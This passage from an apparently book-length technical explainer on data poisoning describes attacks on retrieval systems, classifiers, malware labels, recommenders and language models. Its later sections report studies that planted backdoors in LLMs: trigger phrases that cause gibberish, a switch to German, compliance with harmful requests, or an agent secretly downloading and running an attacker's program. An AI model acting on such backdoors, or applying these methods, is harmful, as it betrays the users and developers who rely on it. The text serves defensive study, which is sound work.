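Strict checking also discards a lot of harmless data. Of 3.3 million images collected for one dataset in 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Websites routinely resize and recompress images, which changes the hashes. A fingerprint that tolerates such changes would keep more images, but attackers can design images to fool it. No hash helps if an insider changed the record before the keeper computed its hash.

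For Wikipedia, the researchers suggested copying articles in random order, or holding each snapshot for a day and then applying corrections from trusted editors. They estimated that waiting a day would catch about 90% of the vandalism that editors eventually revert, while waiting five minutes would catch 50%. Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the problem, but the paper reports no change to the snapshots.

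Governments have since taken up the advice. In 2025 several security agencies jointly warned about both routes and recommended hashes, according to CADE's *Global intelligence and cybersecurity agencies issue joint AI data security framework*. MLex's *Seven national cybersecurity agencies revise Australian AI supply-chain risk guidelines* (2026) reports that a March 2026 update to the Australian guidance, co-signed by agencies from seven other countries, added advice to quarantine and test data before fully adopting it.

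### Five decoys among five documents

Small changes to an attack model can change what an experiment measures. In the best-known tests of PoisonedRAG, the attacker added five decoys for each target question, the system fetched five documents, and the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time. When all five fetched documents are decoys, the language model has no genuine document to draw on, so the test mostly measures whether the model repeats the decoys' claims.

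Korn allowed one decoy per question in a store of 2.68 million passages and had the basic system fetch ten, so the model had up to nine other passages to weigh against the decoy. The decoy included a claim that many older sources were wrong, and the basic system still gave the attacker's answer to 81.9% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. This more demanding test did reveal differences between systems, as a design in which the model writes code to search through a larger body of text gave the attacker's answer only 24.4% of the time. Both designs used the same language model and answered about 92% of questions correctly without decoys.

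Part of that gap may come from dilution, since the second design was given more genuine text. Korn also kept only questions for which the search found a correct document when no decoy was present. That was a sensible way to study conflicting evidence, but it favours the defender, because a real store will sometimes hold no correct document.

The decoy's share of the whole store, about 0.00004%, is not very informative here. For a document store, the attack model should include the number of decoys among the fetched passages as well as the number in the database.

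### When the attacker is a protester

The person adding decoys may be protecting their privacy, like the volunteers who hide Anna from face search, or protesting, like artists who alter their pictures to spoil image generators. *Data Leverage* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2021) discusses poisoning as a way for the public to pressure technology companies, in which case the "attacker" can be an organised crowd.

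The budget in the attack model changes when the attacker is a crowd. Ten thousand real users who each add three misleading records will get past a limit on records per account, and a search for fake accounts will find none. Vincent and colleagues point out that even if the company detects and deletes the decoys, the poisoning becomes a strike, because the company still loses whatever honest data those people would have supplied.

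The same records affect a model the same way whatever the motive, so the technical analysis doesn't change. Motive does matter when the keeper decides how to respond. Vincent and colleagues say the legal position is unsettled and that computer fraud laws may apply. They also warn that decoys can hurt other users, most seriously when a system supports medical decisions.

### A hospital that accepts preprints

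Suppose a hospital runs an assistant that answers clinicians' questions from a document store. The store holds 20,000 internal guidelines and 60,000 preprints, research papers that have not yet been through peer review, which the hospital copies every night from public servers. Its attack model might look like this:

| Line | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | A language model that answers from the ten passages nearest to the question |
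| Goal | One wrong answer: that drug A needs no dose reduction in kidney disease |
| Measure | Share of 50 wordings of the question that get this answer; other answers should not change |
| Knowledge | Partial: knows that the store includes preprints and which public search model it uses; does not know the language model, the guidelines or the clinicians' exact wording |
| Access | Can add preprints and revise their own; cannot edit other documents, change the hospital's "preprint" tag or delete anything |
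| Budget | 3 accounts, 4 preprints each, over three months |
| Adaptation | Has read a description of the hospital's screen; cannot see what it rejects or query the assistant |
| When it acts | When the assistant answers; the hospital does not train on the store |
| Left out | Insiders and break-ins |

In NIST's terms, this is a gray-box attack on integrity through resource control. If the hospital later fine-tunes a model on the same documents, the attacker gains training data control without doing anything more, and the hospital needs a second attack model.

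Filling in the access line shows that a hospital needs to screen every revision of a preprint, not only the first version. Authors can post new versions that differ from the one the hospital screened, just as the images at an old list of addresses may have changed since the list was made.

The attacker's budget of twelve preprints is only 0.02% of the preprints in the store, but at 40 passages each, it provides 480 passages to compete for the ten places in each answer, and a single preprint could fill all ten. The hospital might have expected only one decoy among the ten passages, when all ten could be decoys. Allowing only one passage per document would not be enough, since twelve preprints could still take every place. Allowing at most two passages from preprints in any answer would cap the decoys at two out of ten, however many the attacker posted, but clinicians would see less new research.

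To test the system, the hospital can write twelve harmless decoy preprints about an invented drug, add them to a copy of the store along with a correct guideline, and ask the 50 questions. It should then repeat the test, changing one line of the attack model at a time to assume a single preprint, an attacker who knows the exact question, or an employee who can edit a guideline. If the employee succeeds every time and the outsider almost never does, the hospital should next restrict who can edit the guidelines, because a better screen for preprints would not stop the employee.

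## How decoys move a classifier trained on them

Suppose a malware detector gives every file a score for suspicious features. The 100 benign files in its training database average 2, and the 100 malicious files average 8. Training puts the cut-off halfway between the two averages, at 5, and the detector blocks any file that scores higher. An attacker then adds 25 decoys that score 10 and carry the label "benign". The benign average rises to 3.6 and the cut-off to 5.8, so a malicious file that scores 5.5 now gets through.

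In general, suppose n honest benign records average μ, and the attacker adds m decoys with score d. The decoys make up a share s = m / (n + m) of the benign records. The benign average becomes μ + s(d − μ), so the cut-off moves by

Δ = s(d − μ) / 2.

Here s is 25/125, or 0.2, and d − μ is 8, which gives 0.8. With 10,000 honest benign files, the same 25 decoys would move the cut-off by only 0.01, and the attacker would need 2,500 to move it by 0.8. (In large generative models, the number of decoys may matter more than their share.)

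How far the decoys move the cut-off depends on their share of the benign class, not of the whole database. If the database held 100 benign files and 10,000 malicious ones, the 25 decoys would be 0.25% of all records and would still move the cut-off by 0.8. The shift also depends on how far the decoys' scores are from the benign average. A single decoy with a score of about 164 would move the cut-off as far as all 25, unless the detector caps its scores.

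The decoys at 10 are still above the new cut-off, so the detector classifies them as malicious despite their labels. But they changed the classification of a different file, the one at 5.5. A more flexible model could have classified files near 10 as benign without changing its result for the one at 5.5. The effect of a decoy therefore depends on the kind of model trained on it.

### Wrong labels

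The simplest decoy is an ordinary record with the wrong label. Adding such records or relabelling existing ones is called label flipping. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) tested label flipping on two standard collections of small images, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing. With 20% of the labels poisoned, logistic regression, a simple model with a straight boundary between classes, lost 7 percentage points of accuracy on the digits. The accuracy of a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, changed little, and on the clothing images it never fell by more than 0.7 points.

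The damage doesn't always grow smoothly. *FGSM Attack Transferability from Simulation to Quantum Hardware in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) describes a small quantum classifier trained on 1,134 records of network attacks, along with normal traffic. When the experimenters relabelled 56 or 113 of the attacks (5% or 10%) as normal, the classifier caught every attack in the test set. When they relabelled 170 (15%), it missed 38.7%. All five training runs at that level ended within 0.8 points of the same accuracy, so one unlucky run doesn't explain the result. A keeper who tested only up to 10% would have concluded that the classifier was safe.

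Flips aimed at one class need far fewer records. In *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), relabelling 48 trucks as cars, 0.5% of the training data, made a classifier misclassify 95.7% of trucks as cars. Its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Trucks were only about 3% of the data, so misclassifying all of them could lower overall accuracy by at most about 3 points, which is within the normal variation between training runs. So few flips were enough because trucks were rare, and 48 records were roughly a sixth of them.

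An attacker can plant a backdoor by changing only labels. The checkerboard attack described earlier put the trigger into training images, but an attack called FLIP leaves every image unchanged. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) repeated FLIP on CIFAR-10 with 1,500 changed labels, 3% of the total. When the experimenters added a wave-like pattern to test images, the model gave the attacker's answer 99.7% of the time. Its ordinary accuracy fell from 92.6% to 89.5%. A search of the training images for a trigger would find nothing, because none of them contains it. However, the attack was less dependable than its inventors' figures suggest. With a second trigger, the repeat succeeded 32.4% of the time, compared with the 99.9% they had published.

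Some newer models for tables of data, called tabular foundation models, read labelled rows together with each query. A wrong label in those rows can therefore affect the next query without retraining, as a decoy in a reference database does. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes tests in which some of the malicious rows are labelled "benign".

### Poison chosen by optimisation

In the cut-off example, the best place for a decoy is obviously as far above the benign average as the scores allow. But an image has hundreds of pixel values or more, and the most damaging combination is not obvious. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) showed how to calculate it.

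A support vector machine (SVM) separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest margin between them. Only the records on the edge of the margin, inside it or on the wrong side affect where the boundary goes. The attacker looks for the decoy x that maximises

L(x) = Σₖ max(0, 1 − yₖ f(xₖ)).

The sum runs over a separate set of records that the attacker uses for checking. Each yₖ is the true class, +1 or −1, and f(xₖ) is the output of an SVM trained on the decoy. A record adds to the sum when the SVM misclassifies it or only barely classifies it correctly.

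Biggio and colleagues calculated how a very small change in a decoy's position alters the trained SVM, and used this to find the direction in which moving the decoy raises the errors fastest. Their procedure copies a record from the class under attack and flips the copy's label. It then moves the copy a small step in the calculated direction, retrains the SVM, and repeats until the errors stop rising.

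They tried this on pairs of handwritten digits, such as 7 and 1, with 100 training images per experiment. In the runs they showed, one decoy raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. Flipping the label alone raised it much less. The procedure also visibly changed the images, straightening the lower part of a 7 labelled "1" until it looked more like a 1.

The experiment favoured the attacker, who knew the training data and had to outweigh only 100 honest records. Biggio and colleagues suggested that a real attacker could use similar data in place of the training data. They also had to limit how far a decoy could move, because with a straight boundary the errors can keep rising as the decoy gets more extreme, just as a single file with a score of 164 could shift the cut-off.

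### Influence functions

Optimised poison requires knowing how one training record affects one answer. The direct way to find out is to retrain without the record, which is too slow to do for thousands of records. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, used an approximation from statistics. If training gives a record z slightly more weight, the loss on a target t changes in proportion to

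I(z, t) = −∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

The last factor, ∇L(z), describes how strongly and in which direction the record pulls on the model's parameters. H measures the curvature of the training loss, or roughly how firmly the records as a whole hold the parameters in place. The first factor describes how much a change in the parameters affects the target. Similarly, in the cut-off example, a decoy far from the average pulls hard on it, and a large number of honest records holds it in place.

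For logistic regression on digits, the estimates closely matched what happened when Koh and Liang removed records and retrained. For a small neural network that had not finished training, the correlation was still 0.86.

The model told dogs from fish, using a large pre-trained network with only the last layer retrained, on 1,800 images. It classified 591 of 600 test images correctly. To attack it, the researchers calculated how the influence of a training image would change with each of its pixels, adjusted the pixels slightly, retrained the model and repeated the process. An invisible change to one training image flipped the answer for 57% of the 591 correctly classified images. Altering two images flipped 77%, and altering ten flipped all but one. The researchers attacked each test image separately, with its own altered training set.

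In another trial, Koh and Liang altered one training image to affect 30 photos of Koh's dog, and the model's predictions changed for 16 of them. That image showed both a dog and a fish, and the model was less sure of it than of any other training image. Ambiguous and mislabelled records make good starting points for an attack because the model fits them badly, which gives them more influence over its parameters. Koh and Liang expected the attack to be harder with more training images.

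### Clean-label attacks

The dog and fish pictures kept their correct labels. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) based an attack on this in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* and called it "clean-label". The attacker doesn't need to control the labelling and can leave a picture on the web for someone else to collect and label correctly.

Their method is feature collision, the attack mentioned earlier that adversarial training can weaken. A neural network turns an image into a list of numbers, its features, and the last layer uses those to pick a class. Write f(x) for the features of image x. The attacker picks a target t, say a photo of a fish, and a base image b from the class it should be mistaken for, say a dog. The decoy is the image x that minimises

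‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖².

The first term pulls the decoy's features towards those of the fish. The second keeps its pixels close to those of the dog, and β sets the balance between the two terms. The resulting image looks like a dog to a person, but its features in the network are close to those of the fish. A human checker therefore labels it "dog", and training moves the boundary so that both the decoy and the fish fall on the dog side.

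Shafahi and colleagues used the dog-and-fish task from Koh and Liang's experiment and again retrained only the last layer. They tried 1,099 targets, with one decoy for each, and every attack succeeded. Ordinary accuracy fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points from 99.5%. They point out that this task was unusually easy to attack. The last layer had 2,048 weights and only 1,801 training images to fit, so it could fit all of them, including the decoy.

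A single decoy failed when the whole network was retrained on CIFAR-10. In the first experiment, the features stayed fixed and only the decision boundary could move. This time the features could change too, and the network learned to represent the decoy as an ordinary member of its own class without moving the target.

One attack used 50 decoys made from different base images, each blended with a faint copy of the target at up to 30% opacity. The network then classified a bird as a dog in about 60% of trials. Attacks on planes succeeded 70% of the time when the network was already unsure about the plane, and 53% of the time when the plane was chosen at random. The network was small and had only 74.5% accuracy before the attack.

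The attacker also has to know the network. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) notes that two images with matching features in one network may have quite different features in another. It therefore proposes designing decoys against several networks at once, aiming for decoys that also work on a network the attacker hasn't seen.

### Clean-label attacks in 2025 and 2026

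Researchers still test defences against attacks from this period. *SAGE* (2026), a method for cleaning poisoned data, uses three as its representative clean-label attacks: feature collision, bullseye polytope and gradient matching. Bullseye polytope surrounds the target's features with those of several decoys. In gradient matching, the attacker calculates how training would change the parameters if the target were in the database with the wrong label, then alters the decoys so that training on them changes the parameters in nearly the same way.

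Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, examined how much an attack's success depends on its target. They used gradient matching to try to get each of 100 CIFAR-10 photos of planes classified as each of the nine other classes. They altered 1% of the training images and repeated each attack eight times. The average success rate was 78.94%, but nearly 59% of the attacks worked every time, while 17% worked less than 40% of the time.

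They found that they could often predict the difference without running an attack. They trained 100 clean models and counted how often the models classified each test image correctly throughout training. The attacks succeeded 47.28% of the time on planes that the models classified correctly almost throughout, and 93.83% of the time on those with the least consistent results. Part of that gap is less impressive than it looks, because the least consistent images include some that clean models usually misclassify anyway.

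The gap widened with fewer decoys. For photos of dogs, cutting the altered share from 1% to 0.1% reduced success from 96% to 26% on the consistent images and from 99% to 66% on the others. The prediction did not work on TinyImageNet, a harder collection with 200 classes and only 500 training images in each.

These attacks remain strong when the attacker knows the training data and the model's design. Xu and colleagues assumed this knowledge, and they note that success drops severely when the attacker has to work with a substitute model. Most of the evidence still comes from small images, and it gives little indication of how often an outsider would succeed against a company's private training run.

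### The VirusTotal incident

VirusTotal runs uploaded files through dozens of antivirus products, and many researchers use the results as labels for training malware detectors. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists a 2020 poisoning incident at VirusTotal.

McAfee's researchers noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family. Someone had uploaded many samples within a short time. All had the same compile time and matching text strings, and their code was 74% to 98% similar. The researchers concluded that someone had used a tool that rewrites program code to turn one piece of ransomware into many variants. Some of the variants would not run, yet several antivirus vendors still classified them as members of that family.

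The entry also states that the variants poisoned the dataset that machine-learning models use to identify the family, but it cites no reference for this. It does not name a model that trained on the files or give a detector's accuracy before and after. McAfee observed only a batch of odd files and the labels they received. The claim that any model learned something wrong from them is an inference. AVID's *VirusTotal Poisoning* (2023), an entry in another public database, repeats the account without adding evidence.

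The labels may have been reasonable, since the files derived from that ransomware. The labels could also have come from hand-written rules instead of learned models. No one knows who uploaded the files or why. To show that poisoning occurred, an investigator would need a training database that contained the variants and two models, one trained with them and one without.

### Harmless apps with malicious labels

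*Trust Under Siege* (Lan, Demetrio and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled test of a related attack. Many antivirus scanners look for signatures, such as the fingerprint of a known malicious file. If an attacker hides such a file in a harmless Android app, the app behaves as before but the scanners flag it. Anyone who takes labels from the scanners then records a harmless app as malware. Lan and colleagues call this label spoofing.

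They uploaded 160 such apps to VirusTotal, which flagged them all. On average, 13 of the 62 products flagged each app. As a control, they unpacked and repacked 20,284 harmless apps without adding anything, and VirusTotal flagged none. They limited the number of spoofed uploads to avoid polluting other people's training data, and had those uploads deleted afterwards.

The number of alarms matters because dataset builders differ in how many they require. A builder who required 20 would have rejected nearly all of the 160, but also genuine malware that fewer than 20 products recognise.

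Lan and colleagues simulated the next stage, in which a detector trains on the mislabelled apps. They used about 40,000 apps, half of them malicious, with 80% for training, and first tested for general damage. Training on harmless apps labelled malicious makes a detector treat ordinary features as signs of malware. To keep false alarms at, say, 1 in 1,000 harmless apps, the operator then has to raise the cut-off, so the detector misses more real malware. At that setting, mislabelling 1% of the training set reduced a neural network's detection rate from 54.9% to 43.3%, and mislabelling 20% reduced it to 7.9%. The network's results varied widely between runs, so the smaller drop is uncertain. Boosted trees, which build many decision trees in sequence, were less affected. Their detection rate fell from 85.2% to 83.9% with 1% mislabelled and to 71.8% with 20% mislabelled.

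The second test had a single target, the TikTok app. The experimenters added five slightly different versions of TikTok, labelled as malware, to the training data. These versions made up 0.015% of the total. They trained each detector on ten different splits of the data and checked whether it flagged the real app.

| Detector | Flags TikTok at 1% false alarms | Flags TikTok at 0.1% false alarms | Malware caught at 1% false alarms, before and after |
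|---|---|---|---|
| SVM, permissions and calls | 100% | 0% | 92.5%, 92.1% |
| Boosted trees, permissions and calls | 100% | 0% | 96.6%, 96.5% |
| Neural network, permissions and calls | 80% | 60% | 90.4%, 89.9% |
| Random forest, call sequences | 100% | 90% | 85.4%, 86.0% |
| Random forest, call graph | 100% | 80% | 88.6%, 88.2% |

No detector flagged TikTok in any run without the decoys. Adding them made most detectors flag it at the looser setting, but hardly changed the share of real malware they caught. The stricter setting protected the SVM against as many as 1,000 decoys. It protected the boosted trees against five, but 10 decoys made them flag TikTok in 30% of runs, and 500 did so in every run. The boosted trees were the most robust to general damage from mislabelled apps, so that robustness doesn't guarantee protection against an attack on a single app.

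The test covered only one app, and Lan and colleagues created the five versions by editing lists of features instead of building real apps. Comparing each record with its nearest neighbours did not reliably stop the attack, because the decoys were one another's neighbours. The malicious labels also came from scanners that had correctly recognised a malicious file, so checking that the scanners worked properly would not have exposed the problem. The keeper of a database would have to store the reason for each alarm along with the label.

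### Fake profiles in recommender systems

An online shop might recommend to Carla whatever the 20 customers most similar to her have bought. An attacker who wants to sell a kettle can create accounts that buy the kettle along with the things customers like Carla buy. If five of those accounts are among the 20 most similar to her, the shop is likely to recommend the kettle to her. *IndirectAD* (2025) describes how this kind of attack, called a shilling attack, can raise or lower an item's exposure for one user, a group or everyone.

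Most of a fake profile consists of ordinary purchases or ratings, called filler items, which make it resemble a real customer's. *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* (2025) adds written reviews, so that both the text and the ratings look genuine. It also notes that an attacker can demote an item by promoting its competitors, and that experimenters have carried out such attacks on Amazon, Yelp and YouTube.

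The usual measure of success is the hit rate, the share of honest users whose top K recommendations include the target item. *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* (2026) measures it on users whose profiles the attacker hasn't touched. If the kettle was in the top 10 for 30 of 10,000 such users before the attack and for 900 afterwards, the hit rate rose from 0.3% to 9%. The shop's average recommendation quality could barely change, because only one place in each list is different.

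### Retraining with planted decoys

A keeper who retrains a classifier on data that contains decoys should measure accuracy on the target cases as well as average accuracy. The average alone would have shown no problem with the trucks and almost none with TikTok.

The keeper first trains several models on the clean copy and records how often they already misclassify each target. The targets should include rare classes and the cases where a mistake would do the most harm. It also helps to include both targets that the clean models classified consistently throughout training and targets that they did not. The model's final confidence is a poor substitute for this consistency, since Xu and colleagues found a group of images that were easy to poison even though the finished model was 99.99% confident of them.

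They also propose a measure that takes less computation and needs only a trained clean model. It is the size of the smallest single training step directly towards a wrong answer that makes the model give that answer. A small step suggests that the target is easy to attack.

The decoys should follow the attack model, including whether the attacker controls labels. The keeper should test several shares of decoys, because they had no effect on the intrusion detector at 10% but a large effect at 15%. Each retraining should update the same parts of the model as in normal use. One clean-label decoy was enough when Shafahi and colleagues retrained only the last layer, but not when they retrained the whole network. The cut-off must match the one used in normal operation, since the SVM flagged TikTok every time at one cut-off and never at another.

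The keeper also needs a control classifier, trained with the same number of new, correctly labelled records in place of the decoys. If the targets fail as often with the control, the cause is ordinary variation between training runs or the extra data, not the decoys.

A failed attack may only mean that the keeper built the decoys badly. The repeat of FLIP had an attack success rate of 32.4%, compared with the 99.9% originally reported, although the model's ordinary accuracy was almost identical. The keeper should reproduce a published result on its original dataset before relying on the method. The number of trials also limits the conclusion. If none of 30 independent trials succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 10%, and lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 trials without a success.

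## How many decoys it takes to change a generative model

A generative model produces something new, such as a paragraph or a picture, whereas a classifier picks an answer from a fixed list. The largest generative models train on a sizeable part of the public web. Adding more training data would make poisoning harder if an attacker needed a fixed share of the database, but easier if a fixed number of decoys were enough, because a larger scrape gives an attacker more places to leave them. Experiments support the fixed number for one kind of damage, but the share probably matters more for another.

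Most of these experiments involve language models, which learn to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text before it. Developers first pretrain a model on a huge amount of scraped text, then post-train it on smaller, more carefully chosen datasets to turn it into a chatbot or an agent that can run commands and use other software.

### Two hundred and fifty documents

Earlier studies of pretraining assumed the attacker controlled a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that is 260 million tokens of poison, more than most attackers could realistically plant. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) instead fixed the number of decoys and varied the amount of clean data.

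The researchers planted a backdoor that makes a model write gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appears. Each decoy was a document that began with a little ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. They trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. They trained each of these eight combinations of model size and data three times with each of 100, 250 and 500 decoys, producing 72 models.

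The researchers measured success by comparing the perplexity of each model's text with and without the trigger. Perplexity is low for predictable prose and high for gibberish, and a rise of more than 50 meant that the text was noticeably garbled.

The attack failed with 100 decoys but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. The 250 decoys held about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The backdoor also tended to appear once a model had trained on about the same number of decoys, regardless of how much clean text came between them.

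Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more from each example, which could make up for the dilution. That can't be the whole explanation, because varying the amount of clean data fourfold without changing the model's size gave similar results for both the 600-million-parameter and 2-billion-parameter models.

### Other behaviours, other numbers

The researchers then tried a subtler backdoor, which makes a model switch from English to German after the trigger. To save computing time, they resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a copy saved halfway through. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended on the number of decoys the model had seen. The main exception was when they packed many decoys into the same batch, the group of records that training processes in one step. The model then needed more decoys, perhaps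 because it has to make a certain number of separate adjustments to learn the behaviour.

Fine-tuning gave the same pattern. Souly and colleagues taught Llama 3.1 8B, a chatbot model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. Raising the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 barely changed the number of decoys needed. They also taught the language switch to GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model. With 50 to 90 decoys, the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time at all three dataset sizes they tried. Ninety decoys are 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.09% of the largest.

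The researchers fitted a formula to the fine-tuning results in which the number of decoys needed grows roughly as log log n, where n is the size of the dataset. Under this formula, going from 1,000 examples to 100,000 would raise the number by only about a quarter. They warn that other formulas would fit nearly as well.

The training settings mattered more than the amount of clean data. The number of decoys needed to change GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from 20 to 90 when the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters, fell to a sixteenth of its highest value.

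*SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, using a backdoor that made an agent issue a hidden call to an outside tool. No run with fewer than 750 decoys reached 90% success, even when decoys made up 49% of the data, and success became common only at about 1,000 or more. Near that boundary, the outcome depended on the run's random starting point. The clean examples kept the behaviour tied to the trigger. An attacker who adds more decoys than there are clean examples risks a model that misbehaves without the trigger and is easy to catch.

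| Training and behaviour | Range of clean data | Decoys needed |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, gibberish | 6 to 260 billion tokens | More than 100, at most 250 |
| Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo, answers in German | About 1,000 to 100,000 examples | 50 to 90 at the usual learning rate |
| Fine-tuning a 4-billion model, hidden tool call | 795 to 3,181 examples | At least 750, usually 1,000 |

The 250-decoy result is for one behaviour and one way of training, so a keeper can't treat 250 as a general threshold or assume that 100 decoys are harmless.

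### Whether the backdoor lasts

Further training on clean data weakened the backdoors. In the Pythia experiments, success declined slowly, at a speed that depended on how the decoys had been mixed in, though three examples were too few to show a pattern. For Llama, fine-tuning on 100,000 clean examples brought success close to zero. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, about 100 examples of German questions answered in English cut it to below 30%. Those examples trained directly against the planted behaviour, and a developer who doesn't know about a backdoor couldn't aim so well. (Removing a backdoor that somebody has found is a separate problem, treated later.)

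Souly and colleagues acknowledge limits to their main experiment. The behaviour they tested, producing gibberish, is harmless, and users would notice it at once. Their largest model, with 13 billion parameters, was well below the size of the leading commercial ones. They also didn't put the 72 models through realistic post-training, so the experiment can't show that the effect of 250 documents would survive into a finished product.

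Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a harmful backdoor in models that also went through post-training. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1% were poison, and then turned them into command-line agents using only clean data. The backdoor made an agent download and run a program of the attacker's choice. One version of the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path containing a company's name, so a victim's own request could contain it.

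The backdoor survived, and with the file-path trigger, the largest model ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts. The middle model did so on 51.9% of prompts and the smallest on 13.1%. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols, the largest model's rate was only 10.5%. Without a trigger, the agents almost never ran the command. After pretraining, the poisoned models' average scores on standard tests were within a point of an unpoisoned model's. The finished agents also did about as well as an unpoisoned one on ordinary command-line tasks.

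The most effective decoys were ordinary documents that stated the rule in passing, such as a note about a routine software fix. They worked better than imitation conversations between a user and an assistant, so screening scraped text for chat transcripts would miss these documents.

Every model in this experiment trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from that of their share of the training data. The amounts of poisoned text can still be compared with Souly's. The main tests used about 240 times as much as 250 of Souly's documents contain. But the attack still had some success when poisoned text made up 0.0005% of the training data, or about 500,000 tokens, which is close to the 420,000 in those 250 documents.

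### Damage to ordinary text

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, asked how much poison harms a model's general ability to predict clean text. Their decoys resembled Souly's, with a trigger followed by random text or by a French translation. They trained models of 135 million to about 1.3 billion parameters, each alongside a clean twin with the same design and training schedule, and measured

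Δ = (perplexity of the poisoned model on clean text / perplexity of its clean twin) − 1.

The results roughly followed a power law, Δ ≈ C·εᵃ, where ε is the poisoned share of the tokens. The exponent a was not a whole number, and it varied with model size and training length.

This was surprising because a simple argument implies that the exponent a should be 2. A well-trained model sits at a minimum of the loss on clean text. A small share of poison, ε, shifts the parameters from that minimum by about −ε·H⁻¹g, where g is the gradient of the loss on the poison minus its gradient on the clean data, and H is the curvature of the clean loss, as in the formula for influence functions. Because the slope is zero at the minimum, the clean loss rises in proportion to the square of the distance moved. Ten times less poison should therefore do a hundred times less damage, whereas with an exponent of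 1 it would do only ten times less. Halder and colleagues proved that the exponent is 2, barring special cases, whenever the loss is smooth and the clean model sits at such a minimum.

They trace the broken rule to rare examples that carry much of what there is to learn. Suppose a training method limits how strongly any one record can pull, with a cap τ. A low cap loses some of the information in rare honest records, an error that shrinks like τ^(−β) as the cap rises. A high cap lets each decoy pull harder, so the error from poison grows like ε·τ^γ. Here β and γ describe how fast the two errors change. They balance when τ is proportional to ε^(−1/(β+γ)), and the loss, which goes as the square of the error, is then proportional to

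ε^(2β/(β+γ)).

With β = γ = 1, the exponent is 1. As β gets very large, meaning that rare records hardly matter, the exponent returns to 2.

Nobody sets such a cap when training a language model. The researchers hypothesize that stopping training after a limited time has a similar effect, because the model never finishes learning from the weakest signals in its data. They also used larger shares of poison than backdoor studies do, and they say the law may not hold for very small shares, so extrapolating the curve down to 0.00016% would be a mistake.

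### Why a rare trigger may be different

These findings can look contradictory because the effect of similar decoys seems to depend on their number in one case and on their share in the other. The most likely explanation is that the two research groups measured different outcomes, but neither paper tests this.

Clean text almost never contains the trigger, so a model learns little from it about what should follow the trigger. Suppose a model simply counted what comes after each phrase, much as SpamBayes counts words. If 250 decoys contain the trigger and no honest document does, gibberish follows the trigger 100% of the time, whether the database holds ten million documents or 200 million. If the attacker instead picks a word that occurs in 2% of honest documents, the decoys are about 0.12% of the documents containing that word in the smaller database and 0.006% in the larger one. The malware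 detector's cut-off similarly depended on the decoys' share of the benign files rather than of the whole database.

Decoys meant to lower a model's general quality compete with all of the clean training data, because each clean document helps the model to predict clean text.

Halder and colleagues found a similar pattern in a simplified model that they solved exactly. When each feature of the data appears in only a few records, there is too little clean data to outweigh a decoy that hits that feature, and the damage grows with the number of features hit. When every feature appears in many records, the clean data dilute the effect of each decoy. In one version of the model, cutting the amount of poison to a hundredth reduces the damage to a tenth in the first case and to a hundredth in the second.

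Some evidence complicates this interpretation. Clean training made the language-switching backdoor fade even though the clean data didn't contain the trigger, so clean data are not entirely neutral. The string of symbols did poorly in Hu and colleagues' test, which suggests that rarity alone doesn't make a trigger effective. In Halder and colleagues' experiments, a larger share of poison also meant more decoys, so their argument that share matters rests partly on theory. A direct test would add clean data while keeping the number of decoys fixed, and compare triggers that are absent, uncommon or common in honest text. If the interpretation is right, the extra data should protect mainly against the common triggers.

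In one attack on image generators, the share of altered records clearly matters. Mohus, Li and Yang (2025), in *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning*, changed which features occur together in a model's pictures without changing how often each one occurs. For example, a set of 100 face photos might contain 25 people with glasses and a smile, 25 with only glasses, 25 with only a smile, and 25 with neither. An attacker edits 20 of the photos with only glasses and 20 of those with only a smile, so that 20 show both features and 20 show neither. Half the people still wear glasses and half still smile, but the correlation between the two has risen from 0 to 0.8. In a million photos, the same shift would take 400,000 edits. Mohus and colleagues found that two image generators reproduced such planted correlations while image quality stayed about the same.

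A keeper's attack model should give the number of decoys when the attacker wants a rare, triggered behaviour, and their share of the data when the attacker wants general damage. A policy that allows 0.1% of the text to be unverified would let 1,000 decoys into a fine-tuning set of a million examples, which could be enough for a backdoor.

### False medical articles

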